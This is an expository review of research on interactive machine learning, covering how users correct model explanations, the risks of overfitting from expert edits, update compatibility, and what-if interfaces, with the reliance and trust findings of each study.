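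Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty of them used the full program for 30 minutes, and the other 37 spent the same time with a version that gave no reasons and accepted only labels. The full program produced better classifiers from far fewer labels, but the label-only group's classifiers were better when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages.

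A test afterwards is more relevant to reliance. Participants predicted how a classifier would sort 12 short messages and explained why. For their reasons, users of the full program scored 15.8 out of 24 and the others scored 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, on which users of the full program scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. Someone who can predict a model's answers in this way is well placed to spot cases it will get wrong.

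But the full-program group could see a chart of the classifier's important words during the test, and the other group couldn't. The scores may therefore reflect reading the chart as much as anything learned from half an hour of debugging. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, although the full program had displayed it with every prediction. The comparison also can't separate the effect of seeing reasons from that of changing them. Participants never had to decide whether to rely on a prediction.

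### Turning a correction into new examples

Naive Bayes suits this approach because every word has its own number. A neural network has no single number for the word "Bob" that a user could drag. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, avoid this problem by changing the training data instead of the model. They call their approach explanatory interactive learning, and their version of it, CAIPI, extends active learning:

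1. The program selects an unlabelled case, predicts its label and shows which words or pixels counted most.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the reasons are bad, the user marks the words or pixels that should not have counted.
4. For each marked item, the program makes several copies of the case, changing that item and keeping the label.
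5. The program retrains the model on all the examples, including the copies, and selects another case.

Suppose the classifier correctly files a message from Bob about a goalkeeper under hockey, but mainly because of the sender's name. The user marks "Bob" as irrelevant, and the program adds copies of the message with other senders' names, all labelled hockey. The sender now varies while the label stays the same, so the name becomes less useful for predicting the label.

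A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₂ is the irrelevant feature, and two copies of a case differ only in x₂, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their scores then differ by w₂, so if training gives both a score of exactly 1, w₂ must be 0. The method Teso and Kersting analyse requires only that each score be at least 1, so the copies push w₂ towards zero, but it doesn't always reach zero.

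They tested the copies on photographs of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. However, a program that knew where the squares were had made a perfect correction to every training picture, which no person would do for tens of thousands of them. In another test, with small coloured images, corrections worked well on a classifier designed to use only a few features but had little effect on one that could spread its weight over many.

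The only human participants were 17 students, who watched a simulated system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images over five rounds. They saw the same predictions three times: without explanations, with explanations that came to highlight the right pixels, and with explanations that never did. Six students believed the system had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, compared with 11 after the good explanations and two after the bad ones. The predictions in the last two rounds were right each time, so the bad explanations gave students a reason to doubt the system that its recent predictions did not. This is encouraging for calibrated reliance, but the students made no decisions with the system's help.

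### Penalising a bad reason

Ross and colleagues act on the model's training directly. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss mainly measures how wrong the answers are. They add a penalty for depending on features that someone has marked as irrelevant:

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

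The term before λ₁ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For case n and possible label k, yₙₖ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to that label. If the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.693.

The λ₁ term penalises bad reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add no penalty. The derivative (∂) measures how much the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities would change if feature xₙⱼ changed slightly. Squaring it penalises dependence in either direction. A larger λ₁ gives reasons more weight relative to answers.

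The λ₂ term is a standard penalty on large values of the model's internal numbers, θᵢ. It does not use the user's feedback.

Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000 so that the penalties for answers and reasons are similar in size. With that setting, a marked pixel with a derivative of 0.05 adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5, far more than the 0.105 for a fairly confident right answer. Reducing the derivative to 0.01 lowers the pixel's penalty to 0.1. Training therefore reduces the network's reliance on the marked pixel, but the network can still use it. Ross and colleagues prefer this to deleting the feature because people's marks may be imprecise.

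The researchers had added the grey squares to the digits themselves, so they knew where to mark them as irrelevant. With those marks, the network recovered the accuracy it had reached on digits without squares. In another test, two different rules could classify the coloured images, and the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty marked images, a more realistic amount of work for a person, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

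For users who don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for depending on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert could then inspect models that are accurate for different reasons and pick the one whose reasons are most sensible. The second model in the series relied little enough on the grey squares to match the original accuracy, though no one had marked them.

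Marking a feature as irrelevant would not fully solve the asthma problem. The model would stop counting asthma as a sign of lower risk, but it would not learn that asthma raises the risk. CAIPI has the same limitation, because its users mark only what should not have counted, but EluciDebug's bars let users make a word count towards the other answer. Ross and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting people specify the direction of a feature's effect.

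### When the displayed reason is not the real one

A user can correct a model's reasons only if the program displays them accurately. This is easy in EluciDebug, which shows the word probabilities that the classifier multiplies. For more complicated models, CAIPI uses a method called LIME, which makes many altered versions of a case, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. The alterations are random, so LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the items it picked most often.

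The 2023 paper *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, which adapted an image model using doctors' comments, repeats Teso's warning that explanations of a model's predictions can be fragile and unfaithful to the model. Ross and colleagues had already found an unfaithful explanation. They joined measurements of flowers to unrelated breast cancer records and trained a network on the combination. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network depended on them. Yet the explanation method LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer records, so a user who saw that explanation would have had no reason to object.

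### Frustration, trust and the hope of improvement

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to seeing and correcting a model's reasons. In each of two experiments, 180 online participants imagined sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with help from a naive Bayes classifier. They reviewed 20 emails, and half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each prediction, and others chose three words that the classifier should use.

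The first experiment's classifier was 76.5% accurate on test emails and got five of the 20 wrong. The second experiment's classifier was 94.4% accurate and got two wrong. The researchers told participants who gave feedback that the classifier would use it after the 20 emails, but never updated the classifier during the session.

| | 76.5% accurate model | 94.4% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Higher with explanations, lower with either kind of feedback | No detectable effect |
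| Trust | Lower with explanations, higher with either kind of feedback | Lower with word feedback but no explanations than with neither |
| Expected improvement | Higher with word feedback than with none | Higher with word feedback than with label feedback or none |

Explanations of the weaker model revealed the poor reasons behind its predictions, and participants liked it less. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the model got a quarter of the emails wrong. Participants had the worst experience when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, as the researchers had expected, but there was no sign that the effect of explanations depended on feedback. Explanations increased frustration by about the same amount whether or not participants could give it.

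Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that systems like theirs not show explanations without letting people give feedback, and not ask for detailed feedback without showing explanations. The experiment with the better model supports only the second recommendation. Trust looked somewhat lower when people saw explanations but could not give feedback, though the difference was not statistically significant.

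Feedback raised trust in the weaker model. By contrast, correcting a face detector lowered people's trust in it in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 experiment, and the type of feedback made no significant difference to trust in their 2026 experiments with a text classifier. But like the people who corrected the face detector, participants who suggested words for the weaker model thought it was less accurate than participants who gave no feedback did. They could trust the model more while rating its accuracy lower if they expected their feedback to fix it. The trust question encouraged this, because it was about sorting the boss's emails in the future.

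The improvement people expected had little to do with the improvement that was likely. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the average expectation was 5.2 for the weaker model and 5.0 for the stronger one. When the researchers applied the feedback afterwards, the weaker model gained 7 to 10 percentage points, but the stronger one gained only about 1. Among the 60 people who gave the weaker model no feedback, 17 wrote that it would learn from its mistakes, and only about eight pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Someone who believes a model no longer makes an error has less reason to watch for it, so this misunderstanding could cause over-reliance, though the experiments did not measure whether it does.

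### Explanations while the model is learning

The model in those experiments never changed, but in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) retrained theirs after every answer. Their 36 online participants judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 only gave labels, another saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right, and the third also saw a bar chart of the features that most influenced the prediction.

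Each participant worked with two models, in random order, and judged 20 cases for each. The early model was trained on two examples and started at 50% to 55% accuracy. The late model was trained on 200 more examples and was about 80% accurate.

With explanations, average trust was 2.42 out of 5 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. People who only gave labels trusted both about equally, at 3.14 and 3.0. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help people calibrate their trust. The numbers support this, but the explanations only lowered trust in the bad early model and did not raise trust in the good late one.

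Explanations also raised the average workload rating, from 2.08 to 3.00 for the early model and from 2.25 to 3.14 for the late one. Only people with some knowledge of AI found the task significantly more demanding, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully.

Explanations affected people differently depending on how well they knew the task. Participants who had done well in practice gave more accurate labels when they saw explanations than when they saw predictions alone. Those who had done badly gave less accurate labels with explanations, and they were wrong more often when they agreed with the model. These differences come from small groups and were only just significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.05). If they are real, the explanations made trust more accurate but also worsened over-reliance among the people who most needed help.

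The explanations contained useful clues, since participants rated the reasons behind right predictions higher than those behind wrong ones for both models. Some of this difference probably arose because participants disapproved of any reason for an answer they already disagreed with. The explanations didn't lead to better labels overall. With them, participants labeled 63% of the early model's cases correctly and 55% of the late model's, compared with 62% and 59% with predictions alone. Uncertainty sampling had made the late model's cases harder.

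Ghai and colleagues also collected 258 written comments on the explanations, though nearly half were too vague to use. The most common request, made 81 times, was to give a feature more or less weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Only 28 comments asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. Most people therefore wanted the kind of control that EluciDebug offers. CAIPI and the loss function of Ross and colleagues could have used only comments saying that a feature was irrelevant. Ten comments were about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming, which none of the three methods handles directly.

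### Keyword feedback for a language model

All of this research used classifiers that are simple by current standards. *KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) applies feedback on words to a pre-trained language model. The model represents each document as an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar documents. No single number stands for a word, so the program converts the user's choice of words into training examples, much as CAIPI does.

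The user groups keywords into concepts, such as "nicotine" and "smoker" for smoking, and puts words for unwanted topics in a separate group. The program finds documents that contain the keywords and removes doubtful matches. For example, "baseball" may bring up a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. To catch such cases, the program compares each document with the typical embedding of each group and calculates

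gap = similarity to the closest group − similarity to the next closest group

The method discards documents whose similarity to two groups differs only slightly, because they could belong to either. It also discards documents that resemble another group more than the one whose keywords found them. It then retrains the model to bring documents in the same group closer together and push different groups apart. In tests with a deliberately misleading keyword in each group, the filter removed 43% to 83% of the unrelated documents, along with 6% to 17% of the relevant ones.

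Zhu and colleagues compared KeySI with DeepSI, a system in which users drag whole documents together or apart. Their eight participants were four doctoral students in computer science and four people from other fields. Describing two concepts with keywords took 3.35 minutes on average, and all eight finished within the ten-minute limit. Dragging documents took 7.30 minutes on average, and two people ran out of time. Average workload on a seven-point scale was 1.75 with keywords and 3.63 with documents, and everyone preferred keywords overall. The version of DeepSI in the study had no search function, which probably made it slower to use.

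KeySI users tell the model what should matter, then compare maps of the documents before and after retraining. They don't see why the model placed a document where it did. When participants explored product reviews on their own, some used "bag" to define a group of accessories, found that the group also included reviews of bags for dogs, and moved those reviews to the unwanted group. Checking the result this way could teach users where the model goes wrong, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure reliance or test whether participants could predict the model's mistakes.

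Five of the eight participants thought that dragging documents had helped them understand the topics better, because they had to read the documents. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but the quicker way to correct a model may leave users knowing less about the material, which they need to understand to judge the model.

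## Editing a model and judging whether it improved

People who edit a model see its results on only some of the cases it will handle, so an edit can fix those cases and make the model worse on the rest. In one study, people chose which words a classifier should use, and their edits did not improve it on average. Edits by experts are more promising when the experts know something that is missing from the data. But even an edit that improves the model can lead to worse decisions if the model starts making mistakes where its users have learned to trust it.

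### Choosing words for a sentiment classifier

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) studied feature selection, in which a user decides which features a model may use. Twenty-five researchers and students who knew some machine learning each edited a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier learned from 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants chose whether to keep or remove each of 56 of the most informative features. For each one, the screen showed ten excerpts containing it and the classifier's score with and without it. The classifier retrained after every removal.

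The score was F1, a standard measure that combines two others:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reviews the classifier labels positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds. The scores on the screen came from 100 further reviews, called the development set. The researchers also kept a test set of 2,500 reviews, which played no part in the editing.

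| | Average F1 before editing | Average F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw the classifier improve, but the improvement did not carry over to new reviews. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of particular cases. Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the test set was not significant (p = 0.230). Their summary figures leave some doubt about this, because an average fall of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 would normally be significant with 25 people.

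An experiment with 100 crowdworkers tested what guides people's choices about which words to include in a model. It used invented scores so that a word's emotional tone could conflict with its apparent usefulness. For example, participants might see that including "amazing" would lower the score from 94 to 52. Both tone and score influenced their choices, but tone had about three times as much influence. The 25 participants who edited real classifiers behaved in much the same way.

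Participants had good reason to distrust the score. It typically differed by 0.04 or 0.05 depending on whether the classifier used a word, which is only a few predictions in a set of 100 reviews. Participants removed 28.3 words on average, and the score was higher without the word for 14.2 of these, compared with about 13 if they had removed words at random. The development score did rise, so they probably followed the score mainly when the difference was large.

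### How an edit can fix visible cases and break others

Suppose a classifier treats "slow" as a sign of a negative review. One review in ten contains the word, and 70% of those are negative. The classifier predicts that these reviews are negative if it uses the word and positive if it doesn't. A user sees 100 reviews, ten of which contain "slow". By chance, six of the ten are positive, perhaps because they praise slow-burning thrillers, so the user removes the word from the classifier.

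| | Reviews with "slow" | Right if the word counts | Right if it doesn't | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the user sees (100) | 10 | 4 | 6 | Up 2 points |
| Unseen reviews (2,500) | 250 | 175 | 75 | Down 4 points |

For any one word, a sample with at least six positive reviews out of ten would come up only about 5% of the time. But a user who checks 56 words like this one should expect two or three such samples, and would remove all of those words if they followed the score. Checking the edits against the same 100 reviews can't reveal the mistake. The test set wouldn't help for long either if the user kept looking at it and editing again, because it would become another development set.

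Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulated editing sessions to see whether the result depended on the set-up. The simulated users chose edits by a word's tone, the development score, or a mixture of the two based on the real participants' choices. They deleted features, replaced single words with phrases, or fixed one misclassified document at a time. None of these ways of choosing edits or making them had a significant overall effect on the test score.

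Edits helped slightly when the simulated user had 500 labelled documents and hurt slightly when there were 5,000, presumably because the larger set already contained enough evidence about most words. Edits also improved classifiers that the researchers had severely restricted to prevent overfitting, but those classifiers still performed poorly.

These results come from participants who could only keep or remove words and who saw no explanation of how the classifier worked. Users of EluciDebug, who could see and change the weights of words, did build better classifiers than people who only gave labels. Wu and colleagues would rather have people check the training data and analyse the model's errors than tune individual words, but they do not reject interactive machine learning.

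### Counting the same evidence twice

Overfitting can also happen when users never look at a score. Many interactive systems show users what the model has learned, ask for their opinion and add the answer as new evidence. But the answer partly reflects what they have just seen. If the model has picked up an accidental pattern, users may repeat it, and the system will count their agreement as independent confirmation. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this double use of data.

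Their remedy is to work out what the user knew beforehand. They assume that the user combines this knowledge with the model's estimate according to Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of the user's answer = odds of the model's estimate × strength of the user's own evidence

The system can find the user's own evidence by dividing the odds in the user's answer by the odds the model showed. Suppose a model that predicts product ratings gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4, that the word "sturdy" is relevant. A user with no opinion about the word sees this and also answers 0.8. A system that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply 4 by 4, giving odds of 16 and a probability of 0.94. The corrected system divides 4 by 4 and gets 1, which means no new evidence,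 so the probability stays at 0.8. If the user answers 0.9, the odds are 9 and the user's own evidence is worth 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. The corrected probability is then 0.9, whereas double counting would make it 0.97.

Daee and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in Amazon reviews. The model was trained on 500 reviews and had 824 possible keywords. The analysis covered 45 university students and researchers, who used sliders to rate how relevant 70 of the keywords were. The sliders started at the model's estimates for 22 people and at zero for the other 23. The results are average squared errors on new reviews, so lower is better.

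| Sliders started at | No feedback | Feedback taken at face value | Feedback corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | Not tried |
| The model's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback helped here even without the correction for double counting. The model had fewer reviews than keywords, and people's ordinary knowledge that the word "disappointed" is related to a review's rating could make up for the lack of data. This fits the finding that simulated edits helped most when data was scarce.

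The correction improved predictions for all 22 people, but removing double counting may not be the only reason. Ten of them reported that they had not paid much attention to the model's estimates, so their answers should have needed little correction. For a single keyword, the correction amounts to replacing the model's estimate with the user's answer. This should help whenever people judge keywords better than a model trained on 500 reviews does, whether or not they have seen its estimates. Applying the same correction to the group whose sliders started at zero would have helped to separate these explanations.

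### Experts who know what is wrong with the data

The case for editing is stronger when the data is misleading. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing generalized additive models, the type that predicted bike rentals in the experiment on adjusting forecasts. GAM Changer plots each feature's contribution to the prediction as a curve. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or remove its effect. The program shows how the edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects, and it keeps a history of edits so users can undo them.

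Wang and colleagues, whose team included a physician, edited a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, so they removed its effect. They wanted more evidence before making asthma raise the risk. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients.

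A fall in accuracy is poor evidence against edits like these. Asthma patients in a test set from the same hospitals would also have benefited from the better care that probably explains the asthma pattern. A test set can help reveal patterns that are accidents of a small sample, like the one for "slow", but not patterns that are real in the records and dangerous to act on.

This also makes it hard to check whether the experts are right. In a model for deciding which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a physician removed a peak in risk at around 96°F because it had no physiological explanation, and flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F that might have reflected delayed treatment. Both edits are plausible, but the accuracy figures on the screen came from training data, so they could not have revealed overfitting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't rule out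 overfitting. They planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, which would be a much better test.

Different experts may also produce different models. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, and all of them gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment. The model gave applicants with very little debt a lower chance of repaying. Five of the seven found this reasonable, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five still raised these applicants' scores, one because it seemed wrong to punish people for having no debt. Another data scientist was uncomfortable changing the scores without asking finance experts.

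*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* gives more direct evidence that expert edits can help. The researchers took a model that predicts when children in intensive care can come off a ventilator and removed the three rules on which it and the experts disagreed most. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814 on patients from the same source as the training data, but rose from 0.791 to 0.799 on an external set of patients, a small but statistically significant gain. Both changes were in the opposite direction from those with "slow".

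Other medical projects suggest that expert edits at least do little harm to a model's performance. For *Improving deceased donor kidney utilization*, transplant experts judged three variables in a model less clinically relevant and suggested replacements. AUC was 0.904 before the change and 0.905 after, although the researchers had tried all 20 combinations of replacements and kept the best. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had two senior physicians and the model's developer inspect an additive model and remove contributions they found problematic. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for a more complex model that nobody could inspect this way, a difference well within the margin of error.

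### When a more accurate model leads to worse decisions

Even an edit that improves a model on new cases can cause trouble for the people who use it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, point out that users learn from experience where a model fails, and that an update can make this knowledge wrong. They call an update compatible if it preserves what users have come to rely on, and they measure this as

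compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and the 20 it gets wrong are all elderly. Its user has noticed this, so they decide those 20 cases alone, getting 15 right, and follow the model on the rest. Together they get 95 right. The hospital can now install one of two updates, and the user will keep deciding the same cases alone.

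| | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right about elderly patients (20) | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Model right about other patients (80) | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Model alone, total right | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Compatibility with the old model | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| User and model together, total right | 95 | 85 | 95 |

Update A is the more accurate model, but the pair makes ten fewer correct decisions with it. Telling the user about the change would recover only some of them. A user who now followed the model on every case would get 88 right, and could do better only by recognising some of its mistakes. The old model's mistakes were easy to recognise because they all concerned elderly patients, but the new model's mistakes may have nothing obvious in common.

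Bansal and colleagues found on three high-stakes tasks that ordinary retraining does not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases that the old model got right:

training loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but may make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams (2020)* tried to ease this trade-off by fitting the update to each user. In one test, categories of people such as "Husband" and "Own-child" stood in for users. Across eight versions of the method, the average result ranged from 6.4% worse to 10.2% better, so personalization can help, but not reliably.

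Compatibility is especially important in interactive machine learning because the model may change after every correction. The person who made the correction knows that something has changed, but colleagues who share the model may not. An additive model makes it easier to tell them which predictions have changed. For example, removing the effect of asthma changes predictions only for patients with asthma.

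### Whether users can tell that their feedback helped

Users could reject a bad update if they recognised it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether they can, using an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The analysis covered 280 people recruited online. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The program then searched a small set of ready-made policies (rules for choosing moves) and picked the one that best matched all the corrections so far.

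Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group compared the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. A control group read only that the agent had been updated, and had to accept every update. In that group, updates raised the agent's score on the corrected board 74% of the time, but raised its average score across 18 boards 65% of the time.

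| Correct choices | Saw the corrected board again | Saw the board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that helped, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Updates that did harm, judged across all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the corrected board again kept most of the harmful updates, which is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. But some of these updates may have improved play on the corrected board while making it worse elsewhere. In those cases, participants drew a sensible conclusion from an unrepresentative example, as the user who removed "slow" did. The statistical tests also treat each person's repeated choices as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of the results, though a gap of 30 points is large.

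At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a game for a bonus. Among those who had seen the largest differences, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. This is some evidence of calibrated reliance, which satisfaction ratings would not have revealed. Average satisfaction was similar in all three groups that saw demonstrations, and people who saw the corrected board again gave the highest ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback.

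The most useful demonstration would be difficult to provide outside the laboratory. Finding the board with the largest difference in scores required a correct way to score the agent, and a system that had one could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. A more practical system might show cases where the old and new versions behave most differently, since that doesn't require a way to tell which version is better. The experiment did not test whether these cases would help people as much.

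## Changing the inputs to test a prediction

A what-if interface lets people change a detail of a case, such as a defendant's age or number of previous arrests, and see whether the model's prediction changes. This can improve their knowledge of the model but doesn't change the model itself. In one experiment, people who could do this understood a model better, but in the largest test of decisions they did no better than people who saw a fixed explanation. This may be because changing an input often doesn't make wrong answers easy to spot. In experiments with mazes, explanations that did make them easy to spot reduced over-reliance.

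### What the user can learn

Suppose a model predicts whether a defendant released before trial will break the terms of release. It calculates

score = 0.5 + 0.1 × previous arrests + 0.8 × missed court date − 0.05 × age

where "missed court date" is 1 if the defendant has ever missed one and 0 otherwise. The model predicts a violation if the score is above zero. A 30-year-old defendant has four previous arrests and has missed a court date, so the score is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.2. The user tries three changes, one at a time.

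| Change | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Violation |
| Three arrests instead of four | 0.1 | Violation |
| No missed court date | −0.6 | No violation |
| Aged 40 instead of 30 | −0.3 | No violation |

The user learns that the missed court date was enough to change the prediction, that one fewer arrest would have made no difference, and that a 40-year-old with the same record would get the opposite prediction. If the defendant missed court because of a hospital stay, which isn't among the model's inputs, the user now has good reason to doubt the prediction.

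The table doesn't show whether this defendant will break the terms, or why defendants with certain features do so more often. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained a model on real pretrial records in which a violent offence counted towards a prediction that the defendant would comply. Some participants in a pilot study thought it should count against compliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose. But the records cover only defendants whom judges released, so perhaps judges released people accused of violence only when they seemed especially safe. Changing the offence gives the same result whichever explanation is true. If the second is true, the model would be dangerous to use on the defendants whom judges used to detain.

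In medicine it is even easier to mistake a change in the prediction for a change in the patient. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a professional who would adjust the drugs and doses for a patient with hypertension to see how they affect blood pressure. An ordinary predictive model can't show that effect. If doctors gave the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, the model may predict higher blood pressure for a stronger drug. The paper also warns that inputs are related. Heart rate often rises with blood pressure, so a user who changes only one may be describing a kind of patient who is rare in the model's training data.

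These limits matter less to someone who wants to know what the model will do. In an example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a loan applicant changes a detail and sees the credit score improve, but not by enough to change the decision. The applicant can then look for a combination of changes that would be enough. This is useful even if none of the changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

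### Understanding an admissions algorithm

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing inputs helps people understand a model. Its algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores. The algorithm learned from 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had classified.

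The 199 online participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, and two could only browse 20 fixed applicants. One group of each kind also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as whether a higher verbal or quantitative test score would help an applicant more. Some questions hid an attribute's name so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

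| What participants had | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Being able to change the inputs added about two correct answers, twice as many as the chart did, but it also took nearly five minutes longer. Participants seem to have had the interface during the quiz, so they could have answered some questions by changing the inputs. The scores may therefore partly measure how useful the tool was for looking up answers, rather than what people would remember without it.

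Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions at all, or that it would miss exceptional cases. Understanding the algorithm better doesn't answer either objection. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) did find higher trust in loan decisions with interactive explanations (4.22 out of 5) than without explanations (2.98). But only 15 people took part, divided among four conditions, so this is very weak evidence.

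Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows that changing inputs can improve a user's mental model of an algorithm, which is a step towards calibrated reliance. But participants never had to decide whether to follow the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can use that knowledge to catch mistakes.

### Decisions about defendants and professions

Liu and colleagues measured decisions in three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short online biography described. The first two tasks used seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record. The models were linear, like the one in the example above.

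Liu and colleagues also varied whether the cases resembled the training data. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the professions model on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies therefore differed from the training data. They expected people to contribute more on these cases, where the models would be less accurate.

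| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Static help showed the model's prediction and used colours to mark which facts or words counted for or against it. Interactive help also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete any word from a biography, and the prediction updated after each change. Interactive help also listed the weight of every feature.

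Participants first practised on up to six examples and then judged 20 cases, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar. One group had no help at any point. Two groups practised with static help, then one had no help for the 20 cases and the other had static help. Three groups practised with interactive help, then one had no help, one had static help and one had interactive help. Each group had 216 online participants per task, for a total of 3,888.

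Interactive help did not make people significantly more accurate than static help in any task, on either kind of case. It also did not reduce how often they agreed with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive help throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than people who had static help throughout. The groups were large enough to detect fairly small differences, so a large benefit from these interfaces is unlikely.

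No group was reliably more accurate than the model alone. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model. On unfamiliar cases, people still did worse on the profession task but roughly matched the model on the two crime tasks, mainly because the model was much less accurate than it was on familiar cases.

In the pretrial task, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising a model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants, but the same difference appeared in the group that never saw a prediction. That group's own judgements must have coincided with the model's mistakes less often, since its members can't have recognised mistakes they never saw.

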